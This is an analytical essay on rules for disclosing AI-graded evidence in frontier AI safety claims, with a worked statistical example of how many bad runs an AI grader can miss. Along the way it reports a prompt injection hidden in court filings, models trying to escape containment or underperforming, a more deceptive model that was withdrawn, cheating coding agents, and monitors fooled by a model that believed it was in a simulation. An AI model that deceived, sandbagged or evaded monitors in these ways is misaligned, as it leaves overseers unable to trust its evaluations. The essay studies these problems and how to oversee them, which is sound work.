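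Most disputes never reach this stage. Parties settle, defendants plead guilty, and an opponent who does not know that AI was involved cannot challenge its use. When a challenge succeeds, the judge excludes the evidence from that case only. The vendor can still sell the same system unchanged to another police force, and the next defendant may have to make the same challenge again.

An opponent's motive can also lead to sabotage. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case from August 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, using white text on a white background. The instructions were meant to make any AI system that read the filings respond in the plaintiff's favour. Medeiros and Ross report that the court revoked the plaintiff's right to file electronically and required future documents to be filed in person on paper.

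## Choosing which features to keep in a rule for AI safety claims

The FDA, bank supervisors, journals and courts differ most in who can challenge a model and what happens to a party that does not disclose using one.

| | FDA draft guidance | US bank guidance (SR 26-2) | Journals | US courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model's output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality | A large bank uses a complex quantitative model | An author uses AI for more than basic checks | A party offers expert evidence that relies on AI |
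| Content | Question, context of use, risk grade, test plan and results | Inventory entry, validation results and limitations | Tool and purpose, sometimes human oversight | Proof that the data, the method and its application are reliable |
| Recipient | The FDA, or the company's own files | The bank's managers, and examiners who inspect | The editor, and often readers | The judge and the other side |
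| Timing | Ideally before testing, then with the application or on request | Generally before first use, then throughout use | At submission | Before the judge admits the evidence |
| Who challenges | FDA reviewers | The bank's validators, then examiners | Editors, peer reviewers and readers | The opposing lawyer and her experts |
| Penalty for silence | The FDA may not accept the evidence | None for ignoring the guidance alone | Rejection or correction, if anyone notices | The judge may exclude the evidence |

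Rule 707 would extend the last column to AI output that a party offers without an expert, but it is not in force.

Unlike all of these parties, an AI developer usually needs nobody's permission to release a model, so no official can reject weak evidence before the public relies on it. The failures that matter most are also rare or have never happened, which leaves few outcomes to compare with predictions. A rule copied from drug or banking regulation could therefore look strict but reveal very little.

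### What frontier AI laws require now

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. None of their reporting provisions expressly requires a developer to disclose that AI produced its safety evidence. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring this.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, by the time it releases a frontier model (Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). The developer could publish these summaries without disclosing whether a person or an AI grader read the transcripts. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

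The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Senate's 2026 rewrite, *An Act to amend the general business law*, has almost the same list of report contents. For this purpose, a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

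The Illinois law, SB 315, has the list too, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that the list survived into the enacted version. SB 315 is the first American law to require large AI developers to have third-party audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, at least in the version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), so an auditor could confirm that a company had published its test results without asking how often the AI grader was wrong.

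All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer might break these laws by claiming that its researchers had read every transcript when an AI had done it. A developer that wrote "we reviewed every transcript" would have a better defence. A developer that did not mention the review would not break them unless the omission made some other statement misleading.

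The EU text is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Following the code is optional, because a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that signs the code agrees to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, by the time it puts a model on the market.

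The Model Report must describe how the model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". None of the state laws has a requirement this direct. But the description goes in the report on the model that did the evaluating, so if Model A graded Model B's safety tests, that fact appears in A's report, where a reader who wants to know about B may not look.

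B's report still has to explain how the developer conducted and scored the evaluations, which a developer could hardly do honestly without mentioning an AI grader. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The code therefore leads developers to disclose the use of AI and part of its role, but it is weaker on grounds. Developers must test rigorously, and the code suggests reporting how well human annotators agree as one way to show this, but it doesn't specifically require them to report an AI grader's error rate. The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

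### Proposals to borrow from other regulators

Most proposals to copy drug regulation concern permission to sell. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Andrew Tutt (2017) argued for a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. In *Safe before sale*, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) drew on the FDA's methods to recommend approval gates for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Requiring approval would also help with disclosure, because developers would have a strong reason to explain their evidence.

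Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the falling cost of training would make licensing impossible to enforce, and that licences would concentrate power in a few companies. These are serious objections to controlling who may build a model, but they are much weaker against a disclosure rule, which only has to cover companies that publish safety claims. Those companies are few and easy to find.

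Jonas Schuett (2023) took the idea in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* from banking and corporate risk management. Staff who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate team monitors those risks, and internal auditors check the work of both. Samwald and colleagues divide responsibility in much the same way. The weakness is that everyone involved may work for the same company. Critics of this kind of borrowing can also point out that American bank supervisors decided their own guidance should not cover generative AI.

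Developers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context, from industries where accidents can kill. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how the AI field has adapted the method. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposal to extend safety cases to an earlier stage, the training of new models. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out.

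OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. AI produces some of the evidence. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to escape the company's containment and reach the internet. If they fail, the containment may be sound, or the models may not have tried very hard. Disclosing only that AI tested the containment wouldn't help a reader tell which was true, so OpenAI would also need to explain how it knows that the models made a real effort.

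### A trigger set by the model's role

A journal that asks authors to declare nearly any use of AI learns something, because some authors use none. Asking AI developers the same question would soon be pointless, because every company would answer yes. They may use AI to invent the test scenarios, run the tests, grade the answers and draft the report.

The FDA's trigger, which is whether the model's output supports the decision, is more useful. A rule could test whether the evidence would still support the safety claim with everything AI produced taken out. If it wouldn't, the developer would have to disclose the AI's role and the grounds for trusting it. This would cover a chatbot that chose which incidents to mention in the report, but not one that only corrected the report's spelling.

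To test whether a claim depends on AI, the developer has to remove all the AI evidence at once. Suppose two AI graders independently clear a model of deception, and no person reads the transcripts. Either grader would still support the claim without the other. A developer that removed them one at a time could conclude that neither mattered, although the claim depends entirely on AI.

Drug companies are the first to decide whether the FDA's guidance applies to them, and AI developers would do the same under a rule for safety claims. The best protection is for developers to keep a short record of the AI uses they decided not to disclose, with reasons, which a regulator or auditor could inspect. With these changes, the rule can keep the guidance's trigger.

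### Grading by influence and consequence

The FDA's influence rating carries over better than its consequence rating. If a claim about catastrophic risk is wrong, many people could die, so the consequence rating for such claims is always high. That rating can distinguish them from less serious claims, such as a claim that a chatbot rarely flatters its users, but it can't be used to decide which catastrophic-risk claims need the most scrutiny. A drafter should therefore grade catastrophic-risk claims mainly by influence.

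The influence of AI evidence depends on how the claims in an argument fit together. Suppose a developer's conclusion needs eight independent claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true. The conclusion then has only about a 66% chance of being fully supported. AI evidence for just one of the eight can have a great deal of influence, because the argument fails without that claim. A mistake about one claim matters less if the claims describe alternative safeguards, any one of which would prevent the harm. OpenAI describes its protections as layers that reduce dependence on any single safeguard. But if the same AI monitor supports several layers, they could fail together. Developers should grade each step of the argument and show how the steps connect.

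The FDA assesses a model for a specific context of use, which in drug regulation belongs to the model that produces the evidence. For an AI safety claim, the equivalent model is the grader, and its job can be very narrow, such as marking whether an assistant lied in a set of simulated conversations. The grader can therefore have a specific context of use even if the assistant is a general-purpose model that people use to write poems, check contracts and run software, and so doesn't seem to have one.

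The model under test still has an open-ended range of uses, which no set of conversations can fully represent. Even if the grader is highly accurate on the scenarios it is given, the developer might have left out the dangerous ones. The developer should therefore state the claim's limits, including the version of the model, the tools it could use and the safeguards in place. Samwald and colleagues already ask for the conditions under which a developer's justification would no longer hold. For example, if a developer tested a model without internet access and then gave it access, the claim would no longer apply until somebody had run new tests.

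### A plan fixed before results

A developer can often get a reassuring result by repeating a test. Suppose each grader has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model by luck. If the developer tries five graders and their results are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass the model. A plan that names the grader, the test and the pass mark before anyone sees the results would prevent this, as long as the developer reports every departure from it.

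The EU code includes a weaker version. Developers have to set out in a general framework how they will decide whether risks are acceptable, and confirm that framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. Most of the tests could have finished by then, so the decision rule is not necessarily fixed before the results are known.

A rule can require a fixed plan and still leave room for open-ended testing. Some safety researchers might object to a plan that stopped them from following up surprises, because that is often how they find the most worrying behaviour. The code asks for open-ended testing for this reason. Developers would follow the plan for tests that support a safety claim and label everything else as exploratory. A bad exploratory result should still count against the claim, because people looking for faults don't need a safeguard against finding them too easily,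 and they can explain any false alarm.

Publishing the plan for an AI safety test is riskier than publishing one for a drug trial. The text of the test may end up in the training data of the model being tested, which might then learn to recognise the questions. The developer could instead give the plan to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who would keep it private until testing ended. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let others check later whether anyone had changed them. The plan carries over to AI safety claims if the rule allows private deposit and requires developers to report how many graders, model versions and attempts they tried.

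### Independent test data

The FDA wants test data that the sponsor did not use to develop the model. For AI safety tests, keeping the test data out of the training data is not enough. If a company runs the same audit after every round of training and adjusts the model until the score improves, the audit has shaped the model even if the company never trained on its transcripts. The company should report how often it used a test to guide training, and keep at least one test that it never used this way.

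The grader has to be independent too, and a grader from the same model family as the tested model may not be. A second grader adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 10% of lies, both miss only 1% when their errors are unrelated, but 10% when they always miss the same lies. A developer that relies on two graders should report each one's overall error rate and how often the second catches lies the first missed.

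Graders might also favour one another on purpose. Samwald and colleagues include "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider as sources of risk. A developer could reduce the risk of shared errors by using a grader from another company, but models from different companies often learn from similar text. Human labels are a more independent check, as long as people label the transcripts before seeing the AI's verdict and include some that the AI cleared.

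Independent data still won't contain many catastrophes, and an AI developer can't responsibly wait for them the way a bank can wait a year and count the defaults on its mortgages. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about 3 million independent, representative trials without a failure. Even a model that fails only once in a million uses could fail about ten times a day if it is used 10 million times a day.

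The best available reply is to test the parts of the argument that can be checked against outcomes. The developer can plant transcripts in which a model is known to have lied and count how many the grader catches. If it catches all of 300 such transcripts, its true miss rate on lies of that kind is probably below 1%. Planted lies may be easier to spot than real ones, so this supports a claim about the grader and only indirectly a claim about the model. Developers can also compare their predictions with near misses after release. The EU code treats a near miss involving the model or a similar one as a possible reason to update the Model Report. The independence requirement carries over, but it has to cover the grader as well as the data. Even then, developers cannot measure the risk of a rare catastrophe directly.

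### A reviewer able to force changes

The FDA can refuse a drug and a judge can exclude evidence, but an AI developer in the three American states can generally release a model without a regulator's approval of its safety case. New York will forbid large developers from operating there unless they have filed a disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

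The EU has more power. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A recall can limit later harm, but it won't undo a cyberattack or retrieve copies of a model that its developer released for download. Under the code, developers make the first decision, promising to go ahead only if they have found the risks acceptable.

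Outside reviewers can be useful even without a veto. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in a company that is already searching for them, but not that they could have stopped OpenAI from training its models.

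A reader of a safety claim should also know about any limits on the outside evaluators' work, such as how long they had. The EU code suggests 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, and expects outside evaluators to control the publication of their findings. The shorter time may have been enough for METR, whose project had a narrower aim than a full safety evaluation. The code lets a company go without an outside evaluator if it has looked properly and can't find a qualified one, but the company must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

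Internal reviewers can sometimes stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. But thezvi also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a decision in the "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. It is harder to tell whether reviewers could stop a model that customers badly wanted.

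Bank examiners can ask whether reviews have ever changed a model. AI developers could publish similar information by listing the objections their reviewers raised, what changed as a result, and who overruled the reviewers when nothing changed. They might leave out details that would help an attacker. An external veto would not carry over unless legislators created one. Even without a veto, the published record would at least help outsiders tell whether a reviewer has influence or only signs the form.

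### An inventory and notice of changes

An inventory of AI systems used as evidence carries over more easily than most features. It would list each grader, monitor or scenario-writing model that passes the role test, with its version, its purpose and the safety claims it supports. Leaving out AI tools that don't affect a claim would keep the list short enough to use.

Suppose a company discovers that one of its graders fails to flag lies told in Spanish. With an inventory, it could find every model the grader had cleared and repeat the tests. Otherwise, it might correct only the newest claim and leave older ones uncorrected. Banks use their inventories to find similar weaknesses shared by several models.

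Changing graders can also make comparisons over time unreliable. If the measured deception rate falls from 4% to 2% between two models, but the developer also changed graders, the new model may be no more honest. The developer could run both graders on the same transcripts, much as American companies have to give investors comparable figures when they change a risk model. This should take far less work than repeating the whole audit, so developers have little reason to omit it.

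A grader can become less accurate without changing if the model it grades changes. For example, some monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to cheat, and they become less useful if a later model stops writing such plans down. Samwald and colleagues cite less readable reasoning as an example of what the AI Office may need to know about. The code requires developers to update a Model Report when they have good reason to think their justification has been seriously undermined, and to include a log of what changed. A rule on AI evidence could state that a failed grader counts as such a reason.

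### A named person who answers for the claim

Journals won't list an AI system as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work, and it can't answer for a safety claim for the same reason. The current laws only partly provide for a person who can. New York requires a contact person to handle officials' questions. In the Illinois Senate's version, the lead auditor signs the audit. The EU code assigns responsibility to executives, and the executive who oversees risk monitoring can't also run the research or product business.

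The main difficulty with requiring a signature is that one person can't check thousands of AI-graded transcripts, and a company might choose a junior employee to take the blame. Surveyors already check random samples of bulk output, which would be possible here too. A rule could require the signature of someone with the power to delay the release, and let that person rely on named colleagues for separate parts of the evidence. The signer would confirm that the checks took place and were adequate for the claim, without having to read every transcript.

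The requirement that a manager sign the claim needs almost no change. It gives the manager a personal reason to ask how often the grader is wrong, though it won't reveal a grader's blind spot.

### A penalty for silence

Courts can exclude unreliable AI evidence because a judge decides what evidence to admit. Exclusion does not carry over where no official has to accept the safety case, because a developer that says nothing about its grader can usually release the model anyway. An outside evaluator or a government buyer could still adopt a similar rule by giving no weight to AI evidence whose grounds the developer won't explain.

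Fines are the usual alternative. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer and up to $3 million for each later one. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The fine alone may not persuade a company to delay a profitable release, although an accusation of misleading the public about catastrophic risk would probably do it more harm than the fine.

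Every safety report should include a statement on AI-produced evidence, even if it only says there was none, because a company can be punished for saying nothing only if it was required to answer. Journals are moving towards compulsory statements for the same reason. A compulsory statement also protects honest companies from looking worse than rivals that used AI just as much but didn't mention it. The statement could be public, while the details of the grader went to a regulator in confidence. California already lets developers redact trade secrets and security information, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing it.

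New York may be able to require developers to answer a question about AI-produced evidence without a new law. The office that enforces the RAISE Act can make rules, and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The question seems to fall within that power, though a developer could challenge it in court. In Europe, the AI Office could ask for the same information when it requests a fuller explanation of how a developer scored its tests.

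Developers could also bind themselves. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. New York requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes in detail how it handles industry standards, and can fine a company that breaks its own framework. If the new body adopted a disclosure standard and a company wrote it into its framework, New York could enforce that voluntary commitment. But the founders would be writing the standard for their own products, and might leave out the questions they least want to answer.

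OpenAI has separately called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A capability threshold would settle which models the law covers, but legislators would still have to specify what a developer must disclose about its evidence. A disclosure requirement in one jurisdiction might then spread to others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers its duties under both California's law and the EU's AI Act, and a company that has to measure its grader's errors for one regulator would find it hard to justify withholding the figure from another.

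## Filling in a disclosure for one AI safety claim

This section uses an invented case. A developer ran its new AI assistant through 20,000 simulated office tasks and claims that at most 1 in 1,000 runs contained a serious unauthorised action, such as deleting a customer's records. An AI grader read every run and flagged 12, and people confirmed all 12. They then read 600 of the 19,988 unflagged runs, picked at random, and found nothing the grader had missed.

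Twelve in 20,000 is 0.06%, below the 0.1% in the claim. But only the grader has checked the other 19,388 runs, so whether the claim is true depends on how many bad runs the grader missed among them.

### What 600 clean rereads can show

The claim allows 20 bad runs. People have confirmed 12, so it is true only if the grader missed 8 or fewer.

After *n* clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons. Here, 600 clean checks give an upper limit of 0.5%, or up to about 100 missed runs out of 19,988.

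The exact figure is slightly lower because the number of runs is finite. If the grader missed *d* bad runs, the chance that 600 random rereads include none of them is a product of *d* terms:

(19,388 ÷ 19,988) × (19,387 ÷ 19,987) × (19,386 ÷ 19,986) × …

Each term is about 0.97. The product is just over 5% with 98 terms and just under 5% with 99. So 98 is the largest number of missed runs that the rereads can't rule out at 95% confidence. Adding the 12 confirmed runs gives 110, and 110 ÷ 20,000 is 0.55%, more than five times the rate in the claim.

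The grader may have missed nothing, but the rereads would probably give the same result if the claim were false. If the grader had missed 9 runs, one more than the claim allows, 600 rereads would still have a 76% chance of finding none of them.

To support the claim, people would have to reread about 5,660 unflagged runs, or 28% of them, and find no bad ones. If 9 of the unflagged runs were bad, rereading that many would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The developer could instead keep its 600 rereads and claim only that at most 0.55% of the runs were bad.

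### What the calculation assumes

So far, we have assumed that people miss nothing when they reread a run. Animal-health researchers have to allow for missed infections when they check a shipment with an imperfect test, and *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives a formula for doing so. The formula gives these figures for the invented case.

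| Share of bad runs that people miss | Missed runs still possible after 600 clean rereads | Possible total | Clean rereads needed to support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 110 (0.55%) | About 5,660 |
| 10% | 109 | 121 (0.61%) | About 6,290 |
| Half | 197 | 209 (1.05%) | About 11,320 |

The table treats readers' mistakes as random. If readers always overlook a certain kind of action, such as one buried in a very long log, rereading more runs will not help them find it. The developer can measure this by adding known bad runs to the ones being reread, without telling the readers which they are.

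The runs also have to be a simple random sample. Suppose people instead chose 60 scenarios and reread 10 runs of each. Runs of the same scenario tend to go wrong in the same way, so 10 of them provide less information than 10 unrelated runs. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the usual correction, which divides the sample size by

1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

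where *b* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.2, the correction is 2.8, and the 600 rereads are worth only about 214. Roughly 280 missed runs would then be possible.

Finally, the claim covers only these 20,000 runs. A claim about the assistant's behaviour in general would be harder to support, because the count of 12 bad runs could be low by chance. Even with a perfect grader and independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.097% at 95% confidence. If the grader had missed one bad run, that limit would rise above 0.1%, and the results would no longer support the broader claim.

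### The journal-style sentence

> We used an AI system (Grader 2.1) to help review transcripts of simulated runs. Our staff reviewed the output and take full responsibility for the conclusions.

The reader learns which tool was used, what it was for and who takes responsibility, which is about as much as most journals ask for. But the reader can't tell how many runs there were, whether the claim depends on the grader, or whether anyone looked at a run the grader had passed. "Reviewed the output" could mean reading 12 flagged runs or all 20,000, and a trusting reader will probably assume something closer to 20,000.

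A short statement can be much better than this:

> An AI grader read all 20,000 runs and flagged 12, and people confirmed all 12. People also read 600 random unflagged runs and found none that should have been flagged, so the grader could have missed up to 98 runs, at 95% confidence.

With this version, a reader needs only one addition to see that the claim is unsupported.

### The FDA-style statement

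| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | Did more than 1 in 1,000 of the 20,000 simulated runs contain a serious unauthorised action? |
| Context of use | The grader reads the full log of each run and flags serious unauthorised actions. People check every flagged run and a random sample of the others. |
| Influence | High. For 19,388 runs, the grader's verdict is the only evidence. |
| Consequence | High. A customer who relied on a false claim could lose important data. |
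| Evidence | 12 runs flagged and all confirmed; 600 random unflagged runs reread, with none found bad. |

Both ratings are high, so the model risk is high, as it was for the FDA's hypothetical Drug A. The evidence row contains everything needed for the calculation above, so a reader could find the weakness even if the developer hadn't noticed it.

The statement doesn't identify the grader's version or show whether anyone has tested the grader on known bad runs. Without this information, the reader can put a limit on the number of missed runs but can't tell whether the true number is likely to be near 98 or near zero.

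### The bank-style record

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grader | Version 2.1, in use since August |
| Purpose | Flag serious unauthorised actions in simulated runs |
| Owner | The head of evaluations, by name |
| Validator | A researcher on a separate team, by name, who can stop the developer from publishing the claim |
| Last validation | In February, version 2.0 caught 46 of 50 bad runs planted among runs by the previous assistant |
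| Limits | Reads the log but not the files an action changed; nobody has tested it on runs of more than 200 actions |
| Other uses | Two earlier safety claims |

This record can't support or refute the claim by itself, because it contains no results from the 20,000 runs. But unlike the FDA-style statement, it shows that the grader caught 46 of 50 bad runs (92%), which favours the developer. If that rate still applied, 12 confirmed runs would suggest a true total of about 13, and the claim would probably be true.

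The reader can also see why it may not apply: the developer has changed both the grader and the assistant since February, and the planted runs may have been easier to spot than real ones. The developer should plant new cases in the current assistant's runs. If version 2.1 caught 50 out of 50, its catch rate on cases of that kind would probably be at least 94%. That would support the claim with far fewer than 5,660 rereads.

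For this claim, a reader needs the FDA-style statement and the bank-style record together. They would fit on one page.

### How many bad runs AI graders miss

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct a reported rate for a grader's errors. In terms of bad runs, their formula is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

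They also calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates themselves. In the invented case, people have checked every flag and removed the false alarms, so the formula reduces to the number of confirmed runs divided by the catch rate. With 12 confirmed runs, the estimated total reaches 20 when the catch rate is 60%. A lower catch rate would make the claim more likely false than true.

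Measured catch rates fall on both sides of 60%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested how well AI monitors caught coding models that cheated to pass tests. In one set of tasks, with the models' reasoning hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of one model's cheating but 61% of the cheating by a group of other models. In the invented case, the estimate would be about 14 bad runs at the first rate and nearly 20 at the second.

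Those monitors' thresholds allowed false alarms in 2% of honest runs, which would be about 400 in 20,000 runs. The invented grader had no false alarms, which may mean that it flags only the most obvious cases. A lower threshold would give people more runs to check and might catch some cases that it now misses.

A grader can do far worse on a real product. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the automatic checks on their company's food-ordering agent with a full human review. The checks caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and none of 23 defects in another. At a catch rate of 2 in 9, 12 confirmed runs would imply a total of 54. The samples are small and come from one agent, so the reason for the misses is more useful than the rate. The AI judge's notes often described the problems, but its form had no category for them. It filed 113 of 114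 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice", and the check that could fail a conversation didn't use the judge's scores.

Developers often report the grader's rate of agreement with people, which can hide a low catch rate, the share of unsafe answers that the grader calls unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 93% agreement on 200 answers, 100 that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. People disagreed with it on 1 of the "unsafe" answers and 13 of the "safe" ones. If the grader had called 9,000 out of 10,000 answers safe, with the same error rates, it would have caught 990 unsafe answers and missed 1,170, a catch rate of 46%. The paper calls its harm rates mild underestimates, but in this example the true rate would be 21.6%, more than double the reported 10%.

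Not all graders err in this direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tested judgements about human rights, three of four AI judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, and the fourth did the opposite. In one check from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), the judge missed only 2 of 177 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 112 safe ones. A disclosure should therefore give both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

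Long records of an agent's actions seem especially hard to grade. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), AI judges agreed well with people about whether a coding agent had read forbidden files or damaged its environment, but did worse when they had to follow every action through a long log to decide whether the agent had obeyed its instructions. *RH-Detect* (2026) combined eleven datasets on cheating by AI models, and its four strongest graders were less accurate on the two with long sequences of tool use.

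*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, could distinguish agents that had finished a customer-service task from agents that only claimed they had. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to show that they do.

A catch rate measured on one model may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) scored graders on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 when it marked answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler found that using one model's error rates to correct another's results can reverse which model looks better. The February validation in the bank-style record is therefore weak evidence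 about the new assistant.

The result also depends on what the grader reads. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gave monitors one of three views: the task and the agent's final report, both of these plus a full log of actions, or the log with a list of what each action changed. An agent that deletes a file and doesn't report it would probably pass under the first view.

More information can also mislead a grader. Anthropic tested new monitors on three incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most. In that incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

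### Adding a second grader

Suppose the developer adds a second AI grader, which reads all 20,000 runs and flags the same 12. Both graders may catch nearly everything, or both may miss the same kinds of action. The developer can't tell which from the 12 runs, because both graders caught all of them.

Two graders that each miss 10% of bad runs can both miss anything from 1% of them, if their errors are independent, to 10%, if their errors are fully shared. The share that both miss is

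*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the miss rate of each grader and *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

AI judges' errors can be highly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation, two graders that each miss 10% of bad runs would both miss about 6% of them. Choosing between answers is a different task from finding unauthorised actions, so the correlation for safety graders could be higher or lower.

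It isn't clear how much a grader from another company helps. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors within a company. Both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

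Pairing a strong model with a weaker one may add more independent evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of the leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. If each grader still missed 10%, that correlation would lower the share both miss to 1.6%. But weaker models usually miss more, and the most accurate panel in the main comparison was the three leading models voting together.

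The developer can find out which case applies by testing both graders on bad runs that neither selected, such as planted runs or runs that people found without AI help.

| On 100 known bad runs | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First grader misses | 10 | 10 |
| Second grader misses | 10 | 10 |
| Both miss | About 1 | 10 |
| Second grader catches, of those the first missed | About 9 | 0 |

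A reader therefore needs to know how many of the known bad runs each grader missed, how many both missed, and where those runs came from. Details of each grader's base model, instructions and the material it read can warn the reader that the graders may share errors, but they can't replace the count of runs that both missed.

Whether the graders' errors are independent or shared hardly affects this claim when each grader misses 10% of the bad runs, because the estimated total is about 12 with independent errors and 13 with shared ones. But if each grader missed half of the bad runs and together they found 12, the estimated total would be 16 with independent errors and 24 with shared ones, so the claim would pass only if the errors were independent.

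### A checklist for the reviewer

Rereading a sample of the runs selected for review can't reveal bad runs that were never selected. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins from a review of 141,006 test runs. The company had used an AI agent to search for runs that might have had internet access, but the search missed a set of them. In August, staff came across the missed runs while preparing files for METR and found a fourth incident among them.

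Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is a useful check but a small one, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

A later correction can also change an old result. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on a web-research test from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better detector found three improper solutions that the original had missed. The change is tiny, but three extra cases would use up more than a third of the 8 that the invented claim allows.

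| Sign that the disclosure is incomplete | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| It gives the number of runs graded but not how the developer chose them | Which runs did the grader never see, and why? |
| It says that people "reviewed" the results | How many unflagged runs did people reread, and did they pick them at random? |
| It reports that people found no missed cases, without an upper limit | How many could remain at 95% confidence, and would the claim survive that number? |
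| It treats the human readers as perfect | How many known bad runs did they catch when nobody had pointed them out? |
| It gives only accuracy or agreement with people | How many bad runs did the grader miss, and how many good ones did it flag? |
| The error rate comes from an older grader or a different assistant | Has anyone measured it again on this assistant's runs? |
| Every flag turned out to be correct | What was the threshold, and what did people find just below it? |
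| It does not describe what the grader read | Did the grader see every action and its effects, or only the assistant's own account? |
| It lists only pass and fail | What happened to runs where the grader noted a concern but did not flag it? |
| It says that two graders agreed | On bad runs that neither grader chose, how many did both miss? |
| It describes one grader and one test | How many graders, instructions and thresholds did the developer try first? |
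| It applies results from simulated runs to real use | Which tools, tasks and safeguards differ in real use? |
| It has no date or list of changes | Has the grader, the assistant or the count changed since the test? |
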